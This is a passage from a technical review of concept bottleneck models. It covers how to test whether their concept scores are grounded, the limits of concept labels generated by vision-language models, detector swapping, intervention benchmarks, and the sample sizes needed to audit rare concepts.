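### Other tests of grounding

Koh and colleagues had already tested whether their models relied on the background. They pasted the birds of each species onto a different kind of background, then shuffled the pairings in the test set. Their models' concept errors were about 7%, roughly twice those on the original photographs. The comparison is inexact because the team trained new models for the test, but it suggests that the background affected some concept scores.

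The CBMs still did better than the black-box model, with species error rates of 48% to 50% compared with 63%. According to the team, this is because several species share each attribute, so the model sees it against several backgrounds in training. Rare attributes benefit less, since one shared by only ten species appears with just ten of the 200 kinds of background.

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. They cautioned that existing saliency methods might not suit CBMs.

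Huang, Song and colleagues turned this kind of check into a score in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). For each photograph with a given concept, they drew a box around the peak of its saliency map and checked whether the box contained the right body part. They averaged the results within each concept and then across concepts, so rare concepts counted as much as common ones. The score doesn't measure false alarms because it uses only photographs that have the concept. In one of their examples, removing a bird's head from a photograph lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

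Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered body parts with black patches. Covering the relevant part changed a CBM's concept score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a CEM, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034, close to those in the later audit, although the two teams hid the parts differently. The CBM did somewhat better on photographs of everyday objects, with changes of 0.144 and 0.095.

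Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because CEM concept scores change less when something irrelevant changes. In the bird experiments, this is weak evidence of grounding, since the scores changed just as little when the relevant part disappeared. Saralajew and colleagues also interpret the result as insensitivity. They cite a similar finding from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), in which concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was removed.

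Raman and colleagues also found poor grounding in simple artificial images, where the shape in one position gave no information about the shapes elsewhere. Their models had perfect concept accuracy, yet changing only pixels outside a concept's position could shift its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. The team searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary images would probably cause smaller shifts.

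Concept scores were more stable when the training data contained more varied combinations of concepts. Class-level labels limit this variety in CUB, because 200 species can have at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes.

### Accurate labels can still leave concepts ungrounded

CUB labels attributes by class, so the labels are often wrong for individual photographs and the same attributes always occur together. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) separated these problems by using artificial images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, the label was the poker hand, and every concept label was correct.

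In one version, the three cards were a random draw from the full pack. In another, each of six poker hands always had the same three cards, much as every bird of a species has the same attributes in CUB. Concept accuracy was 99.93% with random cards and 99.99% with fixed hands. About 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for most concepts came from the correct card when the cards were random, according to saliency maps, but the model relied largely on the wrong cards for most concepts when the hands were fixed.

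The two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together in the fixed hands, so the model could not learn from the labels which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and the model learned to use the correct card for it. Class-level labels can therefore prevent grounding even when they are completely accurate.

The results on real chest x-rays were less clear. When Furby and colleagues gave x-rays a shared set of concept labels, the model used similar regions for every finding. Per-image labels produced more distinct regions, but on average less than 40% of the positive evidence for any finding lay inside the areas radiologists had outlined. For some findings, such as lung opacity, the model with shared labels did better on this measure, perhaps because the region it used for every finding happened to be the correct one for those.

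The playing cards also show that a fairly rare concept can still be grounded. In the random version, each card appeared in only 5.8% of images, or about 400 of the 7,000 training images. A detector that always predicted "absent" would have been 94.2% accurate, but the trained model was almost perfect and mostly used the correct card. A few hundred examples were enough because each card appeared with many different neighbours. Playing cards look nearly the same in every image, so concepts that vary more, such as a bird's leg colour or a bone fracture, would probably need more examples.

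## Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Furby and colleagues had a correct label for every card in every image. Most developers have no concept labels, and paying experts to provide them is expensive. Since 2023, many researchers have instead taken the labels from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images together with text. This makes concept-based models much cheaper to build, but it leaves no independent record of which concepts each image shows.

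### Scores from CLIP

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) turned ordinary image classifiers into CBMs without concept labels. They asked GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name and phrases that CLIP did not match strongly to any training images.

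CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two vectors, and their dot product measures how well they match:

```
P[i, j]  =  (CLIP vector of image i) · (CLIP vector of concept j)
```

A new linear layer on top of the classifier's features then learns to reproduce these scores. For each concept, training rescales both the layer's scores and CLIP's to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes them, and maximises their cosine similarity. Cubing turns a score of 3 into 27 but leaves a score of 1 unchanged, so the few images that match a concept best have most of the influence. Unlike binary cross-entropy, this loss should therefore not neglect a rare concept, provided that CLIP gives unusually high scores to images that show the concept.

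The team dropped every concept whose similarity to CLIP's scores on validation images was below 0.45. Finally, they fitted a linear label predictor with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

### Yes-or-no labels from an object detector

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, objected that concepts from such models often do not match the image, and that some, such as "loud music", are not visual. They also began with a language model's list of features for each class, but gave the list to Grounding DINO, a network that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. They labelled a concept 1 if the detector found it with enough confidence and 0 otherwise, and dropped concepts that never got a box. They trained the concept layer on these labels with binary cross-entropy, partly using crops of single boxes, and then trained a sparse label predictor on the layer's scores.

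The detector looks only for concepts on the list for the image's own class. If "red crown" is on the woodpecker's list but not the finch's, every finch is labelled "no red crown", even one with a visible red crown. The labels therefore depend on the class as well as the image, which again rewards a model for looking up attributes by species.

Later papers use both approaches. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes yes-or-no labels from another detector, OWLv2. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) labels chest x-rays that have no concept labels by scoring each concept with a medical version of CLIP and splitting the scores into two clusters, "present" and "absent". This could cause many false positives for a rare sign. If 1% of x-rays show the sign and the scores overlap, the clustering may simply split the other 99% into two groups and label one of them "present".

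### Nothing left to count errors against

Suppose 100 of 10,000 x-rays show a bone cyst, and a VLM labels 200 x-rays as showing one, of which only 20 do. A detector that copies the VLM's labels perfectly has a concept accuracy of 100% against those labels, but its true recall is 20% and its true precision is 10%. If the detector correctly finds a cyst that the VLM missed, its concept accuracy against the VLM's labels goes down.

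Oikarinen and colleagues say their 0.45 cutoff keeps the concepts truthful. The cutoff is based on how closely the concept layer matches CLIP, so it removes concepts that the layer failed to copy but keeps those that CLIP gets wrong. Many of the generated concepts have no human labels, and some could not have any. For example, Debole and colleagues found "A loud, harsh cry" and "A Mohs hardness of 10" on the published concept list for the label-free bird model.

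### Testing the labels against human ones

Debole and colleagues measured the errors on three datasets that have concept labels, and gave every model the same human-written concept list. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the models predict whether the object is a red pill. On CelebA, the models predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes. The third dataset is the bird photographs, with the usual 112 attributes.

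The team first compared the VLMs' labels with human labels. The third VLM, LLaVA-Phi3, answers questions about an image. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over concepts.

| VLM | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

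The team used human labels to fit a threshold for each concept for CLIP, which gave it some advantage. LLaVA was at a disadvantage because the team recorded a concept as absent whenever the model failed to give a usable answer, even after a second request.

Grounding DINO's result on birds is surprisingly good, since the crowdworkers' own labels agree with the class-level ones on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. One possible explanation is that the team followed the original method and checked each photograph only for the attributes listed for that bird's species. Nearly every detection would then match the class-level labels, whatever the photograph showed. This would also explain why the detector did so much worse on the other datasets, where each class covers images with many different attributes. The paper does not give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

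### Label scores beside concept scores

The team then trained five models: a standard CBM with human concept labels, a CBM trained on LLaVA's answers, the label-free CBM, VLG-CBM, and LaBo, which fits a linear label predictor directly to CLIP's similarity scores.

Besides AUC, they measured leakage and disentanglement. For leakage, they ranked the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then predicted the label from the first m concepts, once with the model's scores and once with the true values:

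```
gap(m)   =  label F1 from the model's first m scores
            − label F1 from the true values of the same m concepts

leakage  =  average over m of max(gap(m), 0)
            / (1 − average over m of label F1 from true values)
```

Disentanglement is 1 if each concept score helps to predict only one true concept, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The results are averages over five runs.

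| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Standard CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | CBM with LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Standard CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | CBM with LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
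| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Birds | Standard CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | CBM with LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

On birds, the label-free CBM has nearly the same label F1 as the standard CBM (0.68 vs. 0.69) but a much lower concept AUC (0.25 vs. 0.91). On CelebA, all three published VLM-based methods predict the label better than the standard CBM but predict the concepts much worse.

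The team describes the AUC figures as areas under the ROC curve, but an average of 0.25 over 112 attributes would then be far worse than chance, and the paper does not explain why. The figures may instead be areas under the precision-recall curve, where chance equals prevalence. Every Shapes3D image has exactly five of the 42 concepts (three colours, a size and a shape), so chance would average 0.12, and the lowest score, 0.17, would be slightly above it. In that case, the measure would lack the robustness to imbalance for which the team chose AUC. The standard CBM has the highest concept scores under either interpretation.

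The measure can detect little leakage on birds because the true class-level attributes already identify the species, and a model's scores can hardly do better. The low leakage on birds therefore does not show that the concept scores are free of leakage. A label-free CBM with such poor concepts must be getting its species information from something other than the named attributes. On CelebA, the true attributes do not fully determine the label, so a model's scores can do better than the true attributes and produce a positive gap.

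Some of the team's choices disadvantaged the VLM-based models. The team tuned every model for label F1 and switched off the label-free CBM's 0.45 filter to keep the concept lists equal, so that model kept concepts it would normally drop. The published settings also correct for unbalanced concepts in the standard CBM and the LLaVA-trained one, but not in the other three models.

### How strongly are the two related?

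Debole and colleagues conclude that prediction performance and concept quality are not strongly related. Across all 75 trained models, concept AUC rose with disentanglement (a rank correlation of 0.86), while label F1 rose with leakage (0.64). On the bird data alone, the correlation between label F1 and leakage was 0.97.

The relation between label F1 and concept AUC differs by dataset. Across the five averages in the table, the rank correlation is about 0.9 on Shapes3D, 0.5 on birds and −0.7 on CelebA. Five points are too few for a precise estimate, but these figures suggest that developers cannot rely on label quality to predict which model will have the best concepts.

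The study does not show whether rare concepts fare worse, because it reports only averages and some plots, not recall or prevalence for individual concepts. Its Shapes3D results suggest that rarity is not the only problem. The team reports that the scores of LaBo and the label-free CBM contained little information about the object's shape (or its size, going by the concept numbers given). These were not the rarest concepts if all values are equally common, since each shape then appears in a quarter of the images and each size in an eighth, but each colour in only a tenth.

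### Classifying photographs with Roman law

Accurate final predictions may not require relevant concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by replacing the concept list with words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", or with random strings such as "hboxpfschan". A CBM with linear layers still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of 100 classes of everyday objects and animals. A linear classifier on the same image features, without concepts, reached 91.3%.

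Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Suppose an image has two features, u and v, and the concept layer computes

```
magistrate  =  u + v
mancipatio  =  u − v
```

Half the sum of the two scores is u and half the difference is v, so the label predictor can recover both features and ignore the names. Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version for a concept layer with random weights. With k concepts, d image features and a linear classifier with weights w, the best label predictor on the concept scores reproduces that classifier with an expected squared error of at most

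```
λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²    if k < d
0                           if k ≥ d
```

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for the 2,048 features of its image network, so there are more than enough scores to recover every feature.

The proof assumes that the label predictor can use all the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same small number of non-zero weights per class, such as five. This limit makes it harder to combine many meaningless scores into a useful one, but the comparison still measures label accuracy, and the concepts used can be wrong.

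Tapli and colleagues instead put a non-linear step inside the concept detector. With relevant concepts, the model's accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 85%. Replacing those concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. The non-linear step makes label accuracy more sensitive to the concept list, but does not establish that the model uses each concept as named.

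### A relevance score computed before training

The team also proposes checking the concept list before training. A VLM scores every concept on each image, and a softmax turns the 100 highest scores into shares that add up to 1. The measure, called "Goodness of Concepts", is the average entropy of these shares:

```
H  =  − sum over the 100 concepts of  share × log(share)
```

If all 100 concepts match an image equally well, H is 4.605, the maximum. A lower value means that a few concepts stand out, which the team takes as a sign of relevance. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* gives results for four VLMs, including these two:

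| Images | VLM | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet100 | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| Birds | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| Birds | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365 (scenes) | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| Places365 (scenes) | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

SAIL separates the lists clearly, but with CLIP, the list of Roman law terms appears more relevant to bird photographs than the list of bird attributes. In four of the twelve combinations of dataset and VLM, the relevant list does not have the lowest entropy, so the paper's claim of a consistent separation is too strong.

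Even where the measure works, it describes the list as a whole, and one rare concept has little effect on an average over all images. A VLM that confidently assigns the wrong attributes would still get a low entropy.

### The case for using them anyway

Labelling a million ImageNet images for 4,505 concepts would take about 4.5 billion yes-or-no judgements. Oikarinen and colleagues built their label-free CBM without these labels, in less than a day on one graphics processor. Across five datasets, their label-free CBMs were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the original classifiers. They scored 74.3% on birds, compared with 76.7% for the original classifier, and 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1%. For many tasks, the realistic alternative to a label-free CBM is a black-box model rather than a CBM with expert labels.

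Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Class-level bird labels are the same for every image of a species, so a VLM that correctly labels a bird's legs as not visible is marked wrong. VLMs may also have improved since these tests. Debole and colleagues tested small VLMs that take little compute to run, and they expect larger ones might label better.

A small expert-labelled test set can supply some of the missing reference labels. Precision is easier to check than recall. If an expert looks at 100 reported cysts and confirms 40, precision is roughly 30% to 50%. Recall is harder because the missed cysts are among the thousands of x-rays marked "absent". If an expert checks 300 of those at random and finds no cyst, up to about 1% of all the x-rays marked "absent" could still show one. When only 1% of all x-rays show a cyst, the detector could therefore still be missing nearly every one.

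Testing recall directly requires x-rays that are known to show a cyst. Twenty are enough to identify a useless detector, since one that finds none of the 20 cysts has a recall below about 15%. But confirming that a detector is good takes more, because one that finds 18 of the 20 could have a recall anywhere from 70% to 97%. At 1% prevalence, an expert would have to look through about 2,000 random x-rays to find 20 with a cyst. Searching only the x-rays that the VLM scored highly is faster, but it overestimates recall because it leaves out the cysts that the VLM missed.

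Such a test set covers only the concepts that experts have labelled. Testing 4,505 concepts with 20 examples each would require about 90,000 labelled examples, so a developer has to choose which concepts to check. The concepts with the largest weights in the label predictor are a reasonable place to start, but a rare concept that matters to users may have a small weight because the model never learned to detect it.

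## What concept-level audits and end-to-end tests each detect

Expert labels can reveal failures that a model's final accuracy does not show, as they do for the phishing detector in Bogani and colleagues' user study. The model checks an email for six concepts and then classifies it as legitimate or fraudulent, with 92.3% accuracy on 1,000 test emails. The accuracy column below is calculated from the published recall and precision.

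| Concept | Emails with it | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply request | 33 | 97.4% | 24% | 89% |
| Attachment interaction | 67 | 93.6% | 7% | 71% |
| Operational tone | 416 | 90% | 82% | 94% |
| Problem alert | 501 | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time pressure | 553 | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| Update notification | 262 | 79% | 50% | 62% |

The two concepts with the highest accuracy have the lowest recall. The model misses 62 of the 67 emails that ask the reader to open an attachment, but a detector that never reported this concept would still be 93.3% accurate. Pooled concept accuracy is about 90%, which doesn't reveal the problem. Task accuracy doesn't either. The label predictor reaches only 93% when it receives the recorded concept values, so correcting every concept would gain about one percentage point. (Language models produced those recorded values, guided by experts'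 labels for some of the emails, so some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors.)

### Seven tests compared

| Test | What it needs | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Final labels | Concept errors that change many labels | Missed concepts that are rare or redundant; leakage; reasoning shortcuts |
| Pooled concept accuracy | Concept labels | Widespread concept errors | A rare concept that the model never detects |
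| Recall and precision for each concept | Concept labels, with enough positives for every concept | Misses and false alarms on a particular concept | Correct predictions based on the wrong evidence; leakage |
| Leakage probes | Concept scores, true concepts and final labels | Information about the label beyond the named concepts | Missed rare concepts; shortcuts that work with hard scores |
| Occlusion | The location of the evidence in each image | Scores that ignore the relevant part of the image | Concepts whose scores are always low, since hiding the evidence cannot lower them much |
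| Detector swapping | Several separately trained models and final labels | A code that only one detector and its own label predictor share | Errors that all the detectors share |
| Interventions | True concept values, or a person to supply them | Corrections that do not help or that make labels worse | Concept errors that do not affect the label |

For the phishing detector, only measuring recall would clearly reveal the missed attachments. Interventions would reveal little because correcting the concepts barely improves the label. Swapping in another detector would probably reveal little too, since it would have learned from the same 50 attachment emails and would likely miss the same ones.

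Recall doesn't measure whether a model predicts a concept from the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues' bird model correctly predicted tail attributes from the bird's head, which only a test of the visual evidence could detect. But if a developer can run only one concept-level test, recall and precision for each concept are usually the best choice, because the other tests are hard to interpret for a concept that the model never predicts.

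### Swapping detectors between models

Detector swapping tests whether a concept score means the same thing in different models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train several CBMs separately on the same concepts and labels, then connect the detector of one to the label predictor of another. If model a has detector g_a and label predictor f_a, the loss from using model b's detector is

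```
swap drop  =  accuracy of f_a(g_a(x))  −  accuracy of f_a(g_b(x))
```

The cat-and-dog classifier described earlier shows what swapping detectors can detect. Suppose one model scores fur higher than tail for cats, while another happens to learn the opposite code. Each classifies every animal correctly with its own detector. With the detectors swapped, both call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, so the swap drop is 100 percentage points.

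The team measured this on artificial images of coloured shapes, with five possible labels and ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position. They trained five joint CBMs for each value of λ, the weight on concept errors. The "Swapped detector" column shows averages over 20 pairings.

| λ | Own detector | Swapped detector | True concept values | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
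| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 33.8% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 51.6% |

At λ = 0.01, task accuracy is almost perfect, but a swapped detector does about as well as guessing among five labels. The concept accuracy of 51.6%, which the team describes as chance level, is lower than the 60% that always answering "absent" would achieve, since every image has exactly four of the ten concepts.

Giving the label predictor the true concept values exposes the same failure with only one model but requires concept labels. Swapping is useful when concept labels are scarce, because it requires only final labels and the computing time to train a second model.

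On the bird dataset, with λ = 1, swapping lowered average species accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Mean balanced recall over the 112 attributes was 0.91, and no attribute fell below 0.6. The team concludes that concept detection on this dataset is mostly reliable. These results rule out private codes of the kind found in the artificial images, but they do not show that the detectors use the right evidence. Two detectors that each recognise the species and then look up its attributes would produce the same list and pass the test.

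A similar problem arises in models with a fixed rule, such as the driving models that stop for a pedestrian or a red light. By definition, a reasoning shortcut gives the right label under that rule, so swapping detectors between models with the same rule does not reduce label accuracy. Swapping in a detector from a model with a different rule, such as the ambulance's, could reveal the shortcut.

Swapping is also insensitive to errors on rare concepts. If 1% of x-rays show a cyst, and one hard detector is perfect while the other never reports cysts, the prevalence bound implies that swapping them lowers final-prediction accuracy by at most one percentage point.

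Comparing the detectors' scores can reveal more than comparing their accuracies. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The label predictor mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird, which is also dark. An expert can use disagreement between detectors to find doubtful concepts without concept labels, but it won't reveal a rare concept that all five detectors miss.

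Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to prevent private codes by training one detector with five label predictors at once. Each predictor received the concept scores with a random fifth set to zero. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%. Increasing λ to 1 instead raised it to 100%, so stronger concept training works better when good labels are available.

### What correcting concepts is worth

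Interventions measure how much a model improves when someone corrects its concepts, which task accuracy cannot show. *Measuring What Matters* introduces artificial datasets for this purpose, in which the true rule linking concepts to labels is known. In one, models classify drawings of robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from features such as head shape, foot shape and whether the robot has knees. The images are so small that the detectors can only guess whether a robot has knees.

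A black-box model classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) with the seven relevant concepts classified 84.5% correctly before any corrections, and its accuracy afterward depended on who supplied them. The experiment included concept corrections only for robots whose label was reasonably likely to change as a result.

| Source of corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All concepts |
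|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The CBM becomes more accurate than the black-box model when given perfect concept corrections. Correcting more concepts with the simulated expert's answers makes the CBM less accurate, probably because some of the predictions they replace were more reliable.

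The language model also answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but its corrections slightly lowered the CBM's accuracy. Its errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, where it was right only half the time. Giving the language model the expert's answers about knees raised accuracy with up to one correction to 88.5%, while giving the expert the language model's answers about knees lowered it to 84.0%. Average concept accuracy can therefore miss a weakness on an important concept, whether in a detector or in the person or system making the corrections.

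Task accuracy can also lead a developer to choose a model that improves less when its concepts are corrected. The team trained a version of the CBM that could not count knees as evidence for a Drent, and in practice knees had no effect on its predictions. This version was more accurate before any corrections because it no longer used a knee detector that performed at about chance. Correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two percentage points but raised the original's by about eight, which made the original more accurate.

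The team found an even larger reversal on real images when it compared CBMs trained on human concept labels with label-free CBMs, whose concept labels come from CLIP.

| Images | Concept labels | Accuracy before corrections | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species | Human annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
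| 25 bird species | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird results come from one training run, and the first bird model is limited by noisy annotator labels for individual photographs. Even so, a developer who looked only at task accuracy would choose the CLIP-based model, which scores 45 points higher, although correcting its concepts makes it much worse.

Such a drop could occur because the corrected values are unhelpful or because the original scores carried extra information that any replacement destroys. To separate these explanations on the robots, the team replaced scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers, which left every concept prediction unchanged. For a label-free CBM with concepts written by a language model, this lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on the affected robots. Supplying the true values lowered it by the same amount, so the lost information was enough to explain the drop.

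This check requires no concept labels, but a drop does not always mean corrections will be harmful. A CEM with the relevant concepts lost 16.4 points when given its own concept predictions but gained 18.0 when given the true values. The most informative comparison is between these two results.

### When the class of interest is rare

In many practical tasks, the most important cases are uncommon. In one version of the robot benchmark, only 12.5% of the robots are Drents, so always answering "Glorp" gives an accuracy of 87.5%. A robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, and the detectors are no better than chance on two of these three concepts.

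The table shows accuracy with perfect corrections, averaged over four training runs. ProbCBM is a CBM that represents each concept as a random vector to express uncertainty.

| Model | No corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
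| ECBM | 86.9% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

ProbCBM has the highest accuracy before corrections, which it achieves by calling every robot a Glorp, but the lowest once all concepts are correct. The ordinary CBM moves from the lowest accuracy to the highest. Its final error rate is 2.7%, so it finds at least 78% of the Drents, even if every remaining error is a missed Drent.

The difference comes from how the models handle a correction. The CBM's label predictor was trained on true concept values, so it can use corrected ones. ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with one of two vectors, for "present" or "absent", which are trained to match its detector. When the detector does no better than chance, the vectors become almost identical, and a correction barely changes the label predictor's input.

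Corrections also have to be accurate to help find the rare class. The CBM reached 90.6% accuracy when the simulated expert corrected every concept, but only 87.5% when the language model did, which is no better than always answering "Glorp".

### How people respond to wrong concepts

These benchmarks assume that someone supplies corrections according to a fixed procedure. Bogani and colleagues tested what people actually do. They randomly assigned most participants to one of four groups, which received no help, the model's label, the label with its concepts, or the label with editable concepts. Each person classified ten emails or ten sparrows without feedback. The model classified eight of the ten correctly.

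| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The final analysis included 363 people for the email task and 342 for the sparrow task. The three groups that received help did not differ statistically significantly on either task. People who edited at least one concept were 86% accurate on sparrows, significantly higher than with the label alone, but they may simply have been more motivated.

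Seeing the concepts helped people notice some wrong labels. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw concepts they could not edit. The study found no similar significant benefit on misclassified sparrows.

Wrong concepts may also make people reject a correct label. The team tested this on sparrows the model had classified correctly, after two authors had checked the concepts in each photograph. Among people who could not edit the concepts, each additional concept error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.72. Under the fitted model, a typical person's accuracy on a typical photograph falls from about 96% with no concept errors to 93% with two.

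This evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 0.32 to 1.59, which includes 1, or no effect. The estimated effect differed significantly between people who could edit concepts and those who could not, with no sign of harm in the first group. But the analysis was exploratory, and no photograph had more than two concept errors. The analysis also combined missed and falsely reported concepts, so it does not show whether people notice one kind of error more easily.

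### How many examples an audit needs

To measure recall, a developer needs enough examples that contain the concept. At 1% prevalence, 5,000 random images contain 50 positives on average. Because the number varies by chance, the developer needs about 6,200 images for a 95% chance of getting at least 50 positives.

Suppose the detector finds all of them. Its true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses among n independent positives is (1 − m)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

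```
(1 − m)^n = 0.05,    so    m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Positives, none missed | Upper bound on miss rate | Random images at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 2,000 |
| 50 | 6% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |

Most detectors miss some positives, which makes the estimate less precise. If a detector finds 45 of 50, its true recall could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Narrowing that range to 85% to 95% takes about 140 positives. Serious failures are easier to establish. The phishing detector found 5 of 67 attachment emails, which puts its recall between roughly 3% and 16%.

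Checking many concepts increases the chance that at least one bound is wrong. For 95% confidence that the bounds for all 112 bird attributes hold together, the 3 in 3/n becomes about 7.7, so 50 positives without a miss support an upper bound on the miss rate of only about 14%. The positives also need to be independent, so fifty x-rays from ten patients provide less evidence than fifty from fifty patients.

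### Finding more positives without distorting the result

A developer can avoid labelling thousands of images to find a few positives if other information suggests which images are positive. In a hospital, for example, the developer can label a larger share of the x-rays whose written reports mention a cyst, along with a random sample of the rest. The developer then weights each labelled x-ray by the number of x-rays it represents.

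In this invented example, there are 100,000 x-rays and about 1% show a cyst:

| Written report | All x-rays | Labelled | Weight | With a cyst | Cysts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a cyst | 2,000 | 250 | 8 | 100 | 90 | 15 |
| Does not | 98,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The sample contains 102 positives among 1,250 labelled x-rays, while random sampling would need about 10,000 x-rays to find as many. Without the weights, recall appears to be 91/102, or 89%, and precision 91/126, or 72%. The weighted figures are

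```
recall     =  (90 × 8 + 1 × 98) / (100 × 8 + 2 × 98)       =  82%

precision  =  (90 × 8 + 1 × 98)
              / (90 × 8 + 1 × 98 + 15 × 8 + 20 × 98)       =  28%
```

The correction matters most for precision, because the 20 false alarms in the second row represent 1,960 in the full collection. If the developer instead draws the positives and negatives as two separate random samples, calculating precision from recall, specificity and prevalence makes the same correction.

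The weighted recall estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the two cysts in the second row. It would be 92% if the detector had found both and 72% if it had missed both. A developer who needs a more precise estimate has to label more x-rays whose reports do not mention a cyst, or find a better clue to which x-rays show one. The clue should not come from the detector alone, since cysts it misses will tend to have low scores and end up in the group that is sampled least.

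### The cost of labels and disagreement between annotators

Cost is the main practical objection to concept-level audits. *Measuring What Matters* notes that labelling every example for m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m. An audit is cheaper than labelling a training set, because each concept needs labels only for its own sample. At 20 seconds per x-ray, the 1,250 labels above would take an expert about seven hours. Auditing 112 concepts this way would take nearly 800 hours. Most developers will therefore have to focus on the concepts that users rely on or that would be dangerous to miss.

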